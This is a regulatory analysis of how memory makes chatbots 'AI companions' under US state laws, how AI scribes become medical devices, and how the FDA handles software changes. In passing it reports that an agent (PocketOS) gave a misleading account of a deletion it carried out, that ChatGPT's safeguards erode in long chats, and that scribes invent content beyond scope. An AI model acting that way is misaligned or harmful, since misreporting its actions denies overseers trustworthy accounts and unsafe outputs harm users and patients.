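A chatbot that talks with people about their lives may do harm over weeks of conversation. Memory can add to this risk because it lets the chatbot continue from where the last conversation stopped. Memory alone does not make a system high-risk under the EU AI Act, but several American states have passed laws on AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user. Under some of these laws, memory helps determine whether a product counts as an AI companion.

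### The New York and California definitions

New York enacted its law on 9 May 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all three of the following things. It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences to personalise the conversation and keep the user engaged. It asks questions about emotions that go beyond answering the user. It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user. Only the first element mentions retained information, but the third is hard to meet without it.

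California's SB 243 followed in October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition is slightly broader than New York's because it mentions neither retained history nor unprompted questions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, nevertheless read it as covering only systems that can recall a user's past interactions. That seems right, because a chatbot that cannot recall past interactions can hardly sustain a relationship with the user.

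A hypothetical language-learning app shows how memory alone could bring a product under New York's law. Its chatbot helps users practise Spanish by asking how they feel at the start of each session and chatting about family and work, but it retains nothing between sessions. The app has at most two of the three elements. The developer then adds memory so that learners don't have to reintroduce themselves, and the chatbot starts asking how a sister's operation went. The app now has all three elements, and none of the law's exclusions clearly covers language practice. The developer could argue that it designed a teacher and not a friend, but the app has probably become an AI companion. Its model and purpose haven't changed, and the developer may have tested it only on grammar.

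### What the laws exclude

Both laws exclude customer service bots. New York also excludes systems that a business uses only internally, and those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California's main exclusion covers bots used "only" for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance.

If some users of a note-taking assistant begin to confide in it, the vendor keeps New York's exclusion as long as it still designs and markets the product mainly for efficiency. But the vendor could lose California's exclusion, because people no longer use the assistant only for productivity.

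California also excludes smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that sets timers and plays music could therefore lose its exclusion if an update lets it remember last week's conversations.

### ChatGPT before and after the 2025 rollout

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Until then it had relied on "saved memories", short notes about the user. Willison (2025) records that only paying users got the new version at first. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, on 3 June free users began to receive a lighter version that draws on recent conversations. Users can turn off both kinds of memory in the settings. But The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that in most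 of the world the June update turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled. Users in most of Europe saw a prompt first.

ChatGPT already had memory when the two state laws took effect, New York's on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. The table shows how the laws' definitions apply to a general assistant like ChatGPT, first without memory across chats and then with it.

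| Element of the definition | Without memory across chats | With memory across chats |
|---|---|---|
| New York: retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation | Not met | Met |
| New York: asks unprompted questions about emotions | Depends on the assistant's training | Still depends on training, but the assistant has more to ask about |
| New York: sustains an ongoing dialogue on personal matters | Possible only within one chat | Met if users discuss such matters |
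| New York: designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Unlikely | Disputed |
| California: gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language | Met | Met |
| California: is capable of meeting social needs | Probably met | Probably met |
| California: is able to sustain a relationship across interactions | Doubtful | Probably met |

An assistant with no memory across chats falls outside New York's definition of an AI companion. Whether it also falls outside California's is less certain, because a user can keep one chat open for months and return to it every night.

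Saved memories probably already satisfied the first element of New York's law, which sets no minimum for how much a system must retain or for how long. If so, the April 2025 change left ChatGPT's legal position largely unchanged, although it greatly increased the information the assistant could use in a conversation.

Whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship is open to dispute. The company could argue that personalising a tool is different, and that people use ChatGPT mainly for work and study. But its announcement, which Willison quotes, promoted memory as helpful for "writing, getting advice, learning, and beyond", and advice does not fit easily under efficiency, research or technical assistance.

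The case for covering ChatGPT is stronger in California. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it includes systems that can provide companionship even if they weren't designed to. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gave a similar warning. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious and expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products.

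Turning memory off for one user would probably not take an assistant outside California's definition, which depends on what the system can do. New York's definition depends on how the system is designed, so an operator there might argue that an account with memory permanently off is a different system.

OpenAI knew when it released each version of memory, and users could see a new setting. But neither of the 2025 laws requires a company to tell the state that its product has become a companion. An attorney general would have to find out from complaints, press reports or the company's own announcements.

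### Duties built around single sessions

An operator covered by New York's law must have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though it need not do so more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

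California requires operators to adopt and publish a similar protocol, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 originally required a reminder every three hours for users the operator knew were minors, but California has since replaced its rules for minors.

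These duties fit a single long conversation better than the relationship that the definitions describe. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening for a year never reaches the three-hour reminder. In New York, that user still gets a daily notice, but only that the chatbot is not human, which the user probably knows. A detection protocol may also miss someone who never explicitly mentions suicide but whose messages become more despairing over several months. The laws use memory to identify riskier products but do not require any control that addresses memory.

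### The newer laws regulate memory directly

Both states passed stricter laws for children in 2026. California's law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after long use of ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties apply from 1 July 2027.

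GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines "persistent conversational memory" as a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. Operators must turn it off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. Operators may turn it on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if they have effective controls to keep their safety measures from weakening. One such control would stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on topics the operator considers especially risky. The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, which would affect the nightly user whose sessions are too short to trigger a three-hour reminder.

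Adam's Law also requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them, and document how it reduces those risks, before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A substantial modification is any update to the chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Adding memory across chats would almost certainly qualify. Unlike the EU AI Act's test for substantial modification, California's does not depend on an earlier assessment. If memory turned the language app into a companion chatbot for the first time, the operator would have to assess it as a new one.

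However, the operator carries out the assessment itself. Large operators must have an independent audit by January 2029 and another every two years. They need an extra audit before a modification only if their own assessment finds that it would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

The state's second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), was signed on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. An assistant can therefore fall under the law without having memory. Memory is instead one of 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if it learned the information in an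 earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Operators must check users' ages before offering these features to adults. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each.

LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said in a speech that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about minors' health. The bill restricts only the use of such information, so an operator could apparently store past conversations as long as the chatbot did not draw on the sensitive parts.

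The newer law also closes the exclusion that a general assistant might have relied on, because it exempts a chatbot for efficiency, research or technical help only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State objected that the definition was overly broad and would in effect ban minors from "increasingly essential" online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Business Council's objection is exaggerated with regard to memory, since a homework assistant can explain algebra without recalling a pupil's family troubles. The objection is stronger against the other prohibitions, including one on presenting anything as the chatbot's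 personal opinion. New York's 2025 law still applies alongside the new one.

In other states, the importance of memory varies. *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) begins its definition much as New York's 2025 law does. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it sustains a relationship. An assistant that gains memory may therefore change category in New York but already be in the regulated category in Colorado, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not settled the matter. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists one federal bill that had passed the House and two that had passed committee before California's and New York's laws on minors were signed.

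### Whether memory makes the product more dangerous

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how many people show signs of distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that in a given week, an estimated 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the first group at more than a million people.

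These figures indicate roughly how many people a failed safeguard could affect, but not whether memory contributed. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar users with memory on and off, or at least have figures from before the rollout. People already in crisis may also turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure.

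The Raine case does not settle the question either. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that its memory was among the features that made him dependent on it. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It has argued in court that he misused the product and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Raine died on 11 April 2025, a day after the wider memory began to roll out, so the case could at most provide evidence about the older saved memories. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says that a court has since combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states also sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such laws do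 not depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a companion.

A firmer reason to reassess a chatbot when it gains memory is that earlier tests no longer reflect what people use. Willison points out that ChatGPT can now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations, so past chats keep shaping its answers. A tester who opens a new account sees a chatbot with no history, and the assessed baseline covers only that case. Someone who has spent a year telling it about a divorce gets answers shaped by that year, and no tester has seen the chatbot with that history. The difference could be harmless or even helpful, since a chatbot that knows about the divorce may give more considerate advice. It could also make the chatbot more likely to side with the user. A developer can find out only by testing with realistic histories as well as empty ones.

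### Safeguards in long and remembered conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken within a single long conversation. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Memory creates a related problem, because warning signs can be spread over several conversations that each look ordinary, and a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time would miss them.

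OpenAI has since changed both its models and its tests. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses that followed the company's rules in its own tests rose from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide and from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis. About one in eleven responses to the suicide prompts still broke the rules.

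OpenAI also reported that the updated GPT-5's safeguards work better in long conversations. The company added emotional reliance to its standard model tests and later developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These are closer to how a regular user talks to a chatbot. Parents can now receive safety notifications about a teenager's use, and an age-prediction system applies stricter safeguards to users it classifies as children.

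OpenAI has also given ChatGPT safety summaries, which use earlier context to help it recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, which means they do little for someone who is growing dependent on the chatbot but is not in danger.

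Safety summaries may conflict with New York's new law. If a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about medicines on Wednesday, a chatbot that remembers Monday's remark can respond more carefully. But the law forbids the chatbot to use information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session, such as Monday's remark, and makes no exception for safety. California's law does make one, because its definition of persistent memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the new law, which could specify whether operators may let chatbots remember warning signs.

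## Medical note-taking software that starts to give clinical advice

Medical note-taking software, also called an AI scribe or ambient voice technology, drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. One model turns the speech into text, and a language model condenses the text into a note that the clinician corrects and saves. Adding a single feature, memory, can change a companion chatbot's legal category. Note-taking software gains a longer series of features, and British, European and American regulators start treating it as a medical device at different points in that series.

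### What each feature asks of the doctor

A patient might tell her GP that she is tired and gets breathless on the stairs. The first version of the GP's software transcribes the conversation, and the GP can check the transcript against what the patient has just said. When the vendor later adds summaries, the GP also has to notice what is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong word.

Next the software proposes codes, which health services use to record conditions and American clinics use to bill insurers. The GP can compare a code for tiredness with what the patient said, but if the software proposes the code for anaemia, which nobody mentioned, it has in effect made a diagnosis. Later versions suggest a blood test and name iron deficiency as a possible cause.

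Whether the software is writing notes or suggesting diagnoses, the main control is that a clinician reads and approves the output. A GP can check that a note is faithful by comparing it with the conversation, but to check a diagnosis she has to work it out herself, with the software's suggestion already on the screen.

### The British test

In the UK, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to nine hypothetical products in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026.

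Five of the products are not medical devices, because they produce transcripts, summaries, structured lists, letters or codes for a clinician to review and add no clinical recommendations. The coding product avoids being a device only because it matches terms that somebody said aloud, so the GP's software would probably become a device when it inferred anaemia.

The other four are devices. One offers optional "insights" with diagnoses or treatments, another suggests diagnoses from notes and test results, and a third orders follow-up tests by itself. The fourth only writes summaries, just as one of the exempt products does, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A vendor can therefore turn its product into a device by rewriting its website, and a disclaimer won't undo this if the vendor's other material makes medical claims.

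A device also needs a class. Manufacturers declare class I devices themselves, but an outside approved body has to certify anything in class IIa or above. Software belongs in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes supplying decisive information for a diagnosis or claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work. The MHRA gives the example of software that calculates the probability of a disease for clinicians to rely on when choosing treatment. Naming iron deficiency as the likely cause could meet that test, though proposing a treatment for something the GP has already diagnosed might not.

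The British supplier TORTUS has already moved up a class. Its product was a self-declared class I device when the MHRA held a workshop on such products in February 2026, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. In June TORTUS obtained a class IIa certificate (quoted in TORTUS, 2026). The certificate describes a "clinical decision support tool" that assists clinicians "in the diagnostic pathway", but the outputs it lists are summaries, notes, referral letters and codes, all subject to a clinician's approval. The MHRA would probably leave the same outputs unregulated if the maker claimed only to reduce paperwork.

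The supplier raised its recorded tier before adding more advanced functions, which is the opposite of tier drift. Its chief executive, Dominic Pimenta, says the company is already exploring uses in which the software takes actions and summarises records autonomously. The current certificate would not cover notes that enter the record without approval.

### NHS England's warning and the later reversal

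Until recently, software that wrote summaries probably counted as a medical device in Britain. In April 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advised that software producing only transcripts was probably not a device, but that software using generative AI to summarise probably was and needed registering with the MHRA, as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported. NHS England also told adopters to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks to patients and their data, and monitor the product in use.

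Six weeks later NHS England warned that many clinicians were using non-compliant products. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote on 9 June that some had come in as free trials and that organisations or individuals had bought others directly, according to The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK*. He told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. Any product that summarised consultations needed at least class I medical device status. SSLMCs, which advises GP practices, told them that the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for a non-compliant product.

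Suppliers responded by citing their regulatory status. T-Pro said that its scribe met or exceeded every NHS requirement, but also that its class I registration was not yet complete. If the product wrote summaries, those two statements are hard to reconcile. By September, Tandem Health (2025) was advertising class I status under EU rules and registration with the MHRA.

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a November 2025 search that found 118 AI scribes on offer to UK clinicians, only nine of which were explicitly described as class I medical devices. Some of the other 109 may have produced only transcripts, or had a device status that their makers did not advertise, but these reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

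NHS England opened a supplier registry in January 2026, and it listed 19 companies by March, according to HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026). The companies certify themselves. NHS England's current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says that NHS England checks whether their submissions are complete and does not endorse any of them.

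Then the MHRA's July guidance removed software that only summarises from medical device law. A product that had needed class I status in June 2025 no longer needed it, although it could make the same mistakes and was just as dangerous.

Pimenta complained in a post listed on the blog of his company, TORTUS, that the MHRA had "handed the assurance job to NHS buyers". He has an interest in the matter, since TORTUS had just paid for the certification that the post recommends to buyers. The complaint is still partly right. In a joint letter published the same day as the guidance, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA tell hospital boards to understand what each product can do and to review any change that might alter its regulatory status.

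There is also a case for lighter treatment, because requiring device paperwork for every summariser would delay benefits to patient care, and class I status involves no outside check anyway. TORTUS cites a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, covering 16,470 consultations and other encounters at nine sites, in which clinicians using its software spent 23.5% more time in direct patient care.

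### Two changes of tier in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes, which determine whether an independent "notified body" has to assess a device before sale, according to the Council of the European Union. Under Rule 11, software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other device software is in class I and doesn't need a notified body's assessment.

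AI software that needs this outside assessment also meets the test for high-risk systems in Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that even a software update or an add-on can be high-risk under this test.

A class I scribe is therefore not high-risk by this route. If its vendor releases an update that lets it suggest diagnoses, Rule 11 moves the product to class IIa or higher. A notified body then has to assess it, and the need for that assessment makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act. A vendor that wrongly keeps the product in class I will probably miss its AI Act duties too, because no outside body has reviewed the product.

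Tandem's scribe shows that Rule 11 is open to interpretation even before a product gives advice. The scribe was in class I in September 2025. In February 2026 the company obtained class IIa certification for a separate coding assistant (*Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*), and it later obtained the same certification for the scribe. The later announcement, *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR*, describes the scribe's job as generating notes during the consultation. If class IIa is correct for that job, other scribes in class I may already be misclassified.

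The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act change little here. They narrow the definition of a safety component, but this does not affect a scribe sold by itself because it is a whole product. They also allow the Commission to switch off individual AI Act requirements where product law protects people equally well. That could reduce a scribe maker's duties without taking the scribe out of the high-risk tier.

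The Commission's proposed revision of the device rules, published in December 2025, would move medical devices to a section of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. It would also reword Rule 11 so that some software could return to a lower class. A scribe that fell back to class I would no longer need assessment by a notified body, and so would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

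### The American exemption for advice

American law is more permissive about advice. Congress excluded software for administrative tasks such as billing from the definition of a device, so a scribe that only proposes billing codes is not normally a device. The Medical Republic reported in 2025 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not regard scribes as devices, because they summarise information that clinicians can review for themselves.

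Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can also go unregulated if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with a patient's medical information or other medical knowledge, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, without relying primarily on the software.

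The FDA revised *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on these conditions, in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally counted as a medical device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

In the United States, the GP's software could therefore suggest iron deficiency without counting as a medical device, as long as it showed its reasons. That condition is a weaker safeguard than it looks when the software uses a language model, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones, as with the PocketOS agent's account of the deletion it carried out. A doctor who reads them may wrongly believe she has checked the basis for the suggestion.

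The table applies the three sets of rules to each feature. It assumes that the vendor makes no medical claims beyond the feature itself.

| Feature | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| Summary for review | Not a device since July 2026 | Unsettled; Tandem's scribe went from class I to IIa | Normally not a device |
| Codes for terms spoken aloud | Not a device | Unsettled; Tandem's coding assistant is class IIa | Not a device if used only for billing |
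| Suggested tests or treatments | Device, class I or IIa | Device, class IIa or higher | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis |
| Possible diagnoses | Device, probably class IIa | Device, class IIa or higher | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis |
| Orders placed without review | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device |

### Errors in notes and errors in advice

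The published error rates come mostly from one supplier's product. Business Reporter's *Reaping the benefits of AI while keeping healthcare risks at a minimum* describes a study in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences summarised by TORTUS's software. The software invented something in 1.47% of cases and left out details in 3.45%. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

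Figures for whole notes are worse. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* reports that only 34% of notes in live use were free of inventions before the company added an automatic correction system, and 86% were afterwards. By the company's own measure, then, about one note in seven still contained something nobody said. The two sets of figures may also be based on different definitions of an invention.

In the article, the engineer Khalil gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" but is recorded as taking 500mg twice daily. If the software only takes notes, the error misleads only a clinician who later reads the note and relies on it. If the software also gives advice, it may use the wrong dose to suggest a change of treatment. The GP then sees a sensible suggestion based on that dose, and has to go back to the note to find the error.

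Omissions probably become even more serious. They were more than twice as common as inventions in the sentence study, and a suggestion doesn't show what the software left out. If the summary drops an allergy, a proposed prescription can look normal. NHS England also warns that software may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. A careful reader could catch that error in a note, but an advice feature might treat the diagnosis as established and no longer check for other causes.

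Clinicians may also check the software's output less as it improves. In tests under the MHRA's AI Airlock, a scheme that lets companies try out products with the regulator's guidance, TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989, or roughly one error in a hundred. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records participants' concern that such reliability would make users scrutinise the output less. Clinicians in the same discussions acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. This is a fair defence of using the software to take notes, but a weaker one of using it to give advice, since errors in a treatment suggestion have different consequences from errors in a note.

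### Advice that nobody added

Note-taking software can also go beyond its purpose without a new feature. In the AI Airlock tests, TORTUS found possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes with its safeguards off and 20% with them on. The company ran and analysed the tests itself, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, but a supplier has little reason to exaggerate this problem. Out-of-scope content is not necessarily a diagnosis, however.

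One safeguard, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use. There, the model went beyond its purpose during ordinary consultations, when clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. The improvement to 20% therefore probably came more from a separate filter that removes invented content.

Users can cause the same problem with a free-text instruction. A GP who asks for the note "with anything I might have missed" may get a list of possible diagnoses from a product sold only for documentation. The MHRA holds that misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, though it expects manufacturers to design against them. The product can therefore carry some of the risk of a diagnostic tool while legally remaining documentation software.

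### Who has to notice

The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider whether a product is a medical device each time they change it. Manufacturers know their plans best, but they also bear the cost if the product is a device. Reviewing each feature separately may not be enough. At the February workshop, participants considered a health coach from the weight-loss company Numan, which positions it as a wellness product. Long-term memory, blood test results and personalised advice each seemed minor, but together they made the coach look like a medical device.

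Hospitals are the next to see a change, and NHS England wants their contracts to give them rights over new functions, including when a supplier updates its AI model. It also tells them to buy scribes that connect to the patient record, because it expects these products to order medicines and tests in future. A hospital that follows this advice will already have that connection when a supplier switches such a feature on. The clinical safety standards for NHS software still apply to products that are not medical devices, but device law does not require their manufacturers to monitor them after release.

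Workshop participants suggested that makers of unregulated scribes publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how they keep it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement, but the statement would give hospitals a written baseline to compare with the next update.

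## How medical device regulators handle changes to approved software

Once software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must decide after each change whether the regulator needs to review it again. The FDA, the American regulator, has had guidance on that decision since 1997, and its system is probably the oldest of its kind still in use. The FDA's test is whether the review that let the device onto the market still covers the version in use, and it does not assign a new risk class.

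Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 took this route. The other nine went through De Novo classification, for devices with no suitable predicate.

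After clearance, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This includes improvements, so an update meant to improve patients' results significantly will probably need a new clearance. Good test results do not remove this requirement, because the rule depends on what a change could do.

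### The FDA's four questions

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives manufacturers four questions to work through in order. The guidance is based on a binding regulation but is not itself binding.

Question 1 is whether the change strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else. If so, the manufacturer can usually record its reasoning and release the patch.

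Question 2 is whether the change only returns the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared. In two of the FDA's examples, a laboratory analyser mixes up new and old records about its chemicals, but the answers differ. In one, the specification was right and the code was wrong, so the manufacturer can correct the code and file a note. In the other, the specification was badly worded and the repair needs a new database, so the manufacturer has to go on to question 3.

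Question 3 has two parts. The first is whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control. Significant harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Software failures tend to be systematic, so manufacturers often cannot estimate how likely they are. In those cases, the FDA wants them to judge the risk by its severity alone. In one example, a manufacturer adds a measurement to a brain activity monitor. A calculation error could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, so the monitor needs a new clearance.

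The second part of question 3 concerns the device's safeguards. The FDA gives the example of a surgical robot that stops if its position sensors disagree by too much. If the manufacturer lets the instrument tip travel further before the robot stops, the manufacturer needs a new clearance, even if it has analyzed the wider limit and found it safe. If the manufacturer keeps the old limit and only changes the software to calculate the movement more accurately, it can go on to question 4.

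The FDA's Question 4 is whether the change could significantly affect the device's clinical function or performance. For example, a manufacturer needs a new clearance if it makes a laboratory analyser 20% faster by giving samples less time to react, because this could make results less accurate. It does not need one if it makes the analyser 5% faster by moving samples to the test area more quickly. The FDA adds that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new clearance even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and risks.

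If none of the answers calls for a submission, the manufacturer can release the change but must document why it did not submit it. The FDA may see that record only if one of its investigators asks for it. As with substantial modifications under the EU AI Act, the company that would bear the cost of a new review usually decides whether the change needs one.

### Several changes and one baseline

A manufacturer that makes several changes at once should assess each one separately and then all of them together. For example, an update to a ward monitor might lower the alarm's volume at night and move the flashing warning to a second screen. Either change alone might be acceptable because the other signal remains, but together they could leave a nurse unaware of an emergency.

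The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version of a device with the one in their most recent clearance. If the FDA cleared a monitor that waits ten seconds before sounding its alarm, and five updates each add a second to that delay, the manufacturer should treat the fifth update as a five-second change. A manufacturer that compared each version only with the previous release would see five one-second changes and might never submit any of them.

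When the cumulative effect of the changes becomes significant, the manufacturer submits a new 510(k). The submission should describe the earlier changes that did not need one, if a first 510(k) would include that kind of detail, so that reviewers can see how much the device has changed. Once they clear it, though, the 15-second delay becomes the new baseline.

### Predetermined change plans

Developers of AI devices often know that they will want to retrain their models. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change plan together with a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. Article 43(4) of the AI Act also exempts planned changes, but gives much less detail on what a plan must contain.

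The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission. The previous version, published under the same title in 2024, explains each part in detail.

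In the 2024 version, the description should list a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should state how often they will occur, whether the software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital. The test protocol covers the data, retraining, evaluation and release, including how users will learn of the update. The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

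A plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain its model on more patients of the same kind, adapt the device to images from another make of scanner, or tune it for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. A plan cannot change the device's intended use. With few exceptions, the FDA also expects the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, to stay the same, because it finds changes to them hard to judge in advance. Software cleared to detect possible strokes on scans could not start recommending treatments under a plan. A general promise to improve performance would not qualify because nobody could test it.

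If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or go to court. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

The 2022 law also limits how far planned changes can shift the baseline for comparison. If a manufacturer's predicate is a device with a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes. It can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

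Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already been updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out). The protocol also required checking that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

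### How many devices have a plan

Few AI devices have a change plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 (5.4%) had one. Almarie and colleagues found a higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

These counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 devices gained a plan in 2024, only 15 did so in 2023 and 2025 combined, even though the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. The two teams may have used different versions of the FDA's device list or counted plans differently. By either count, at least five in six AI devices have no plan.

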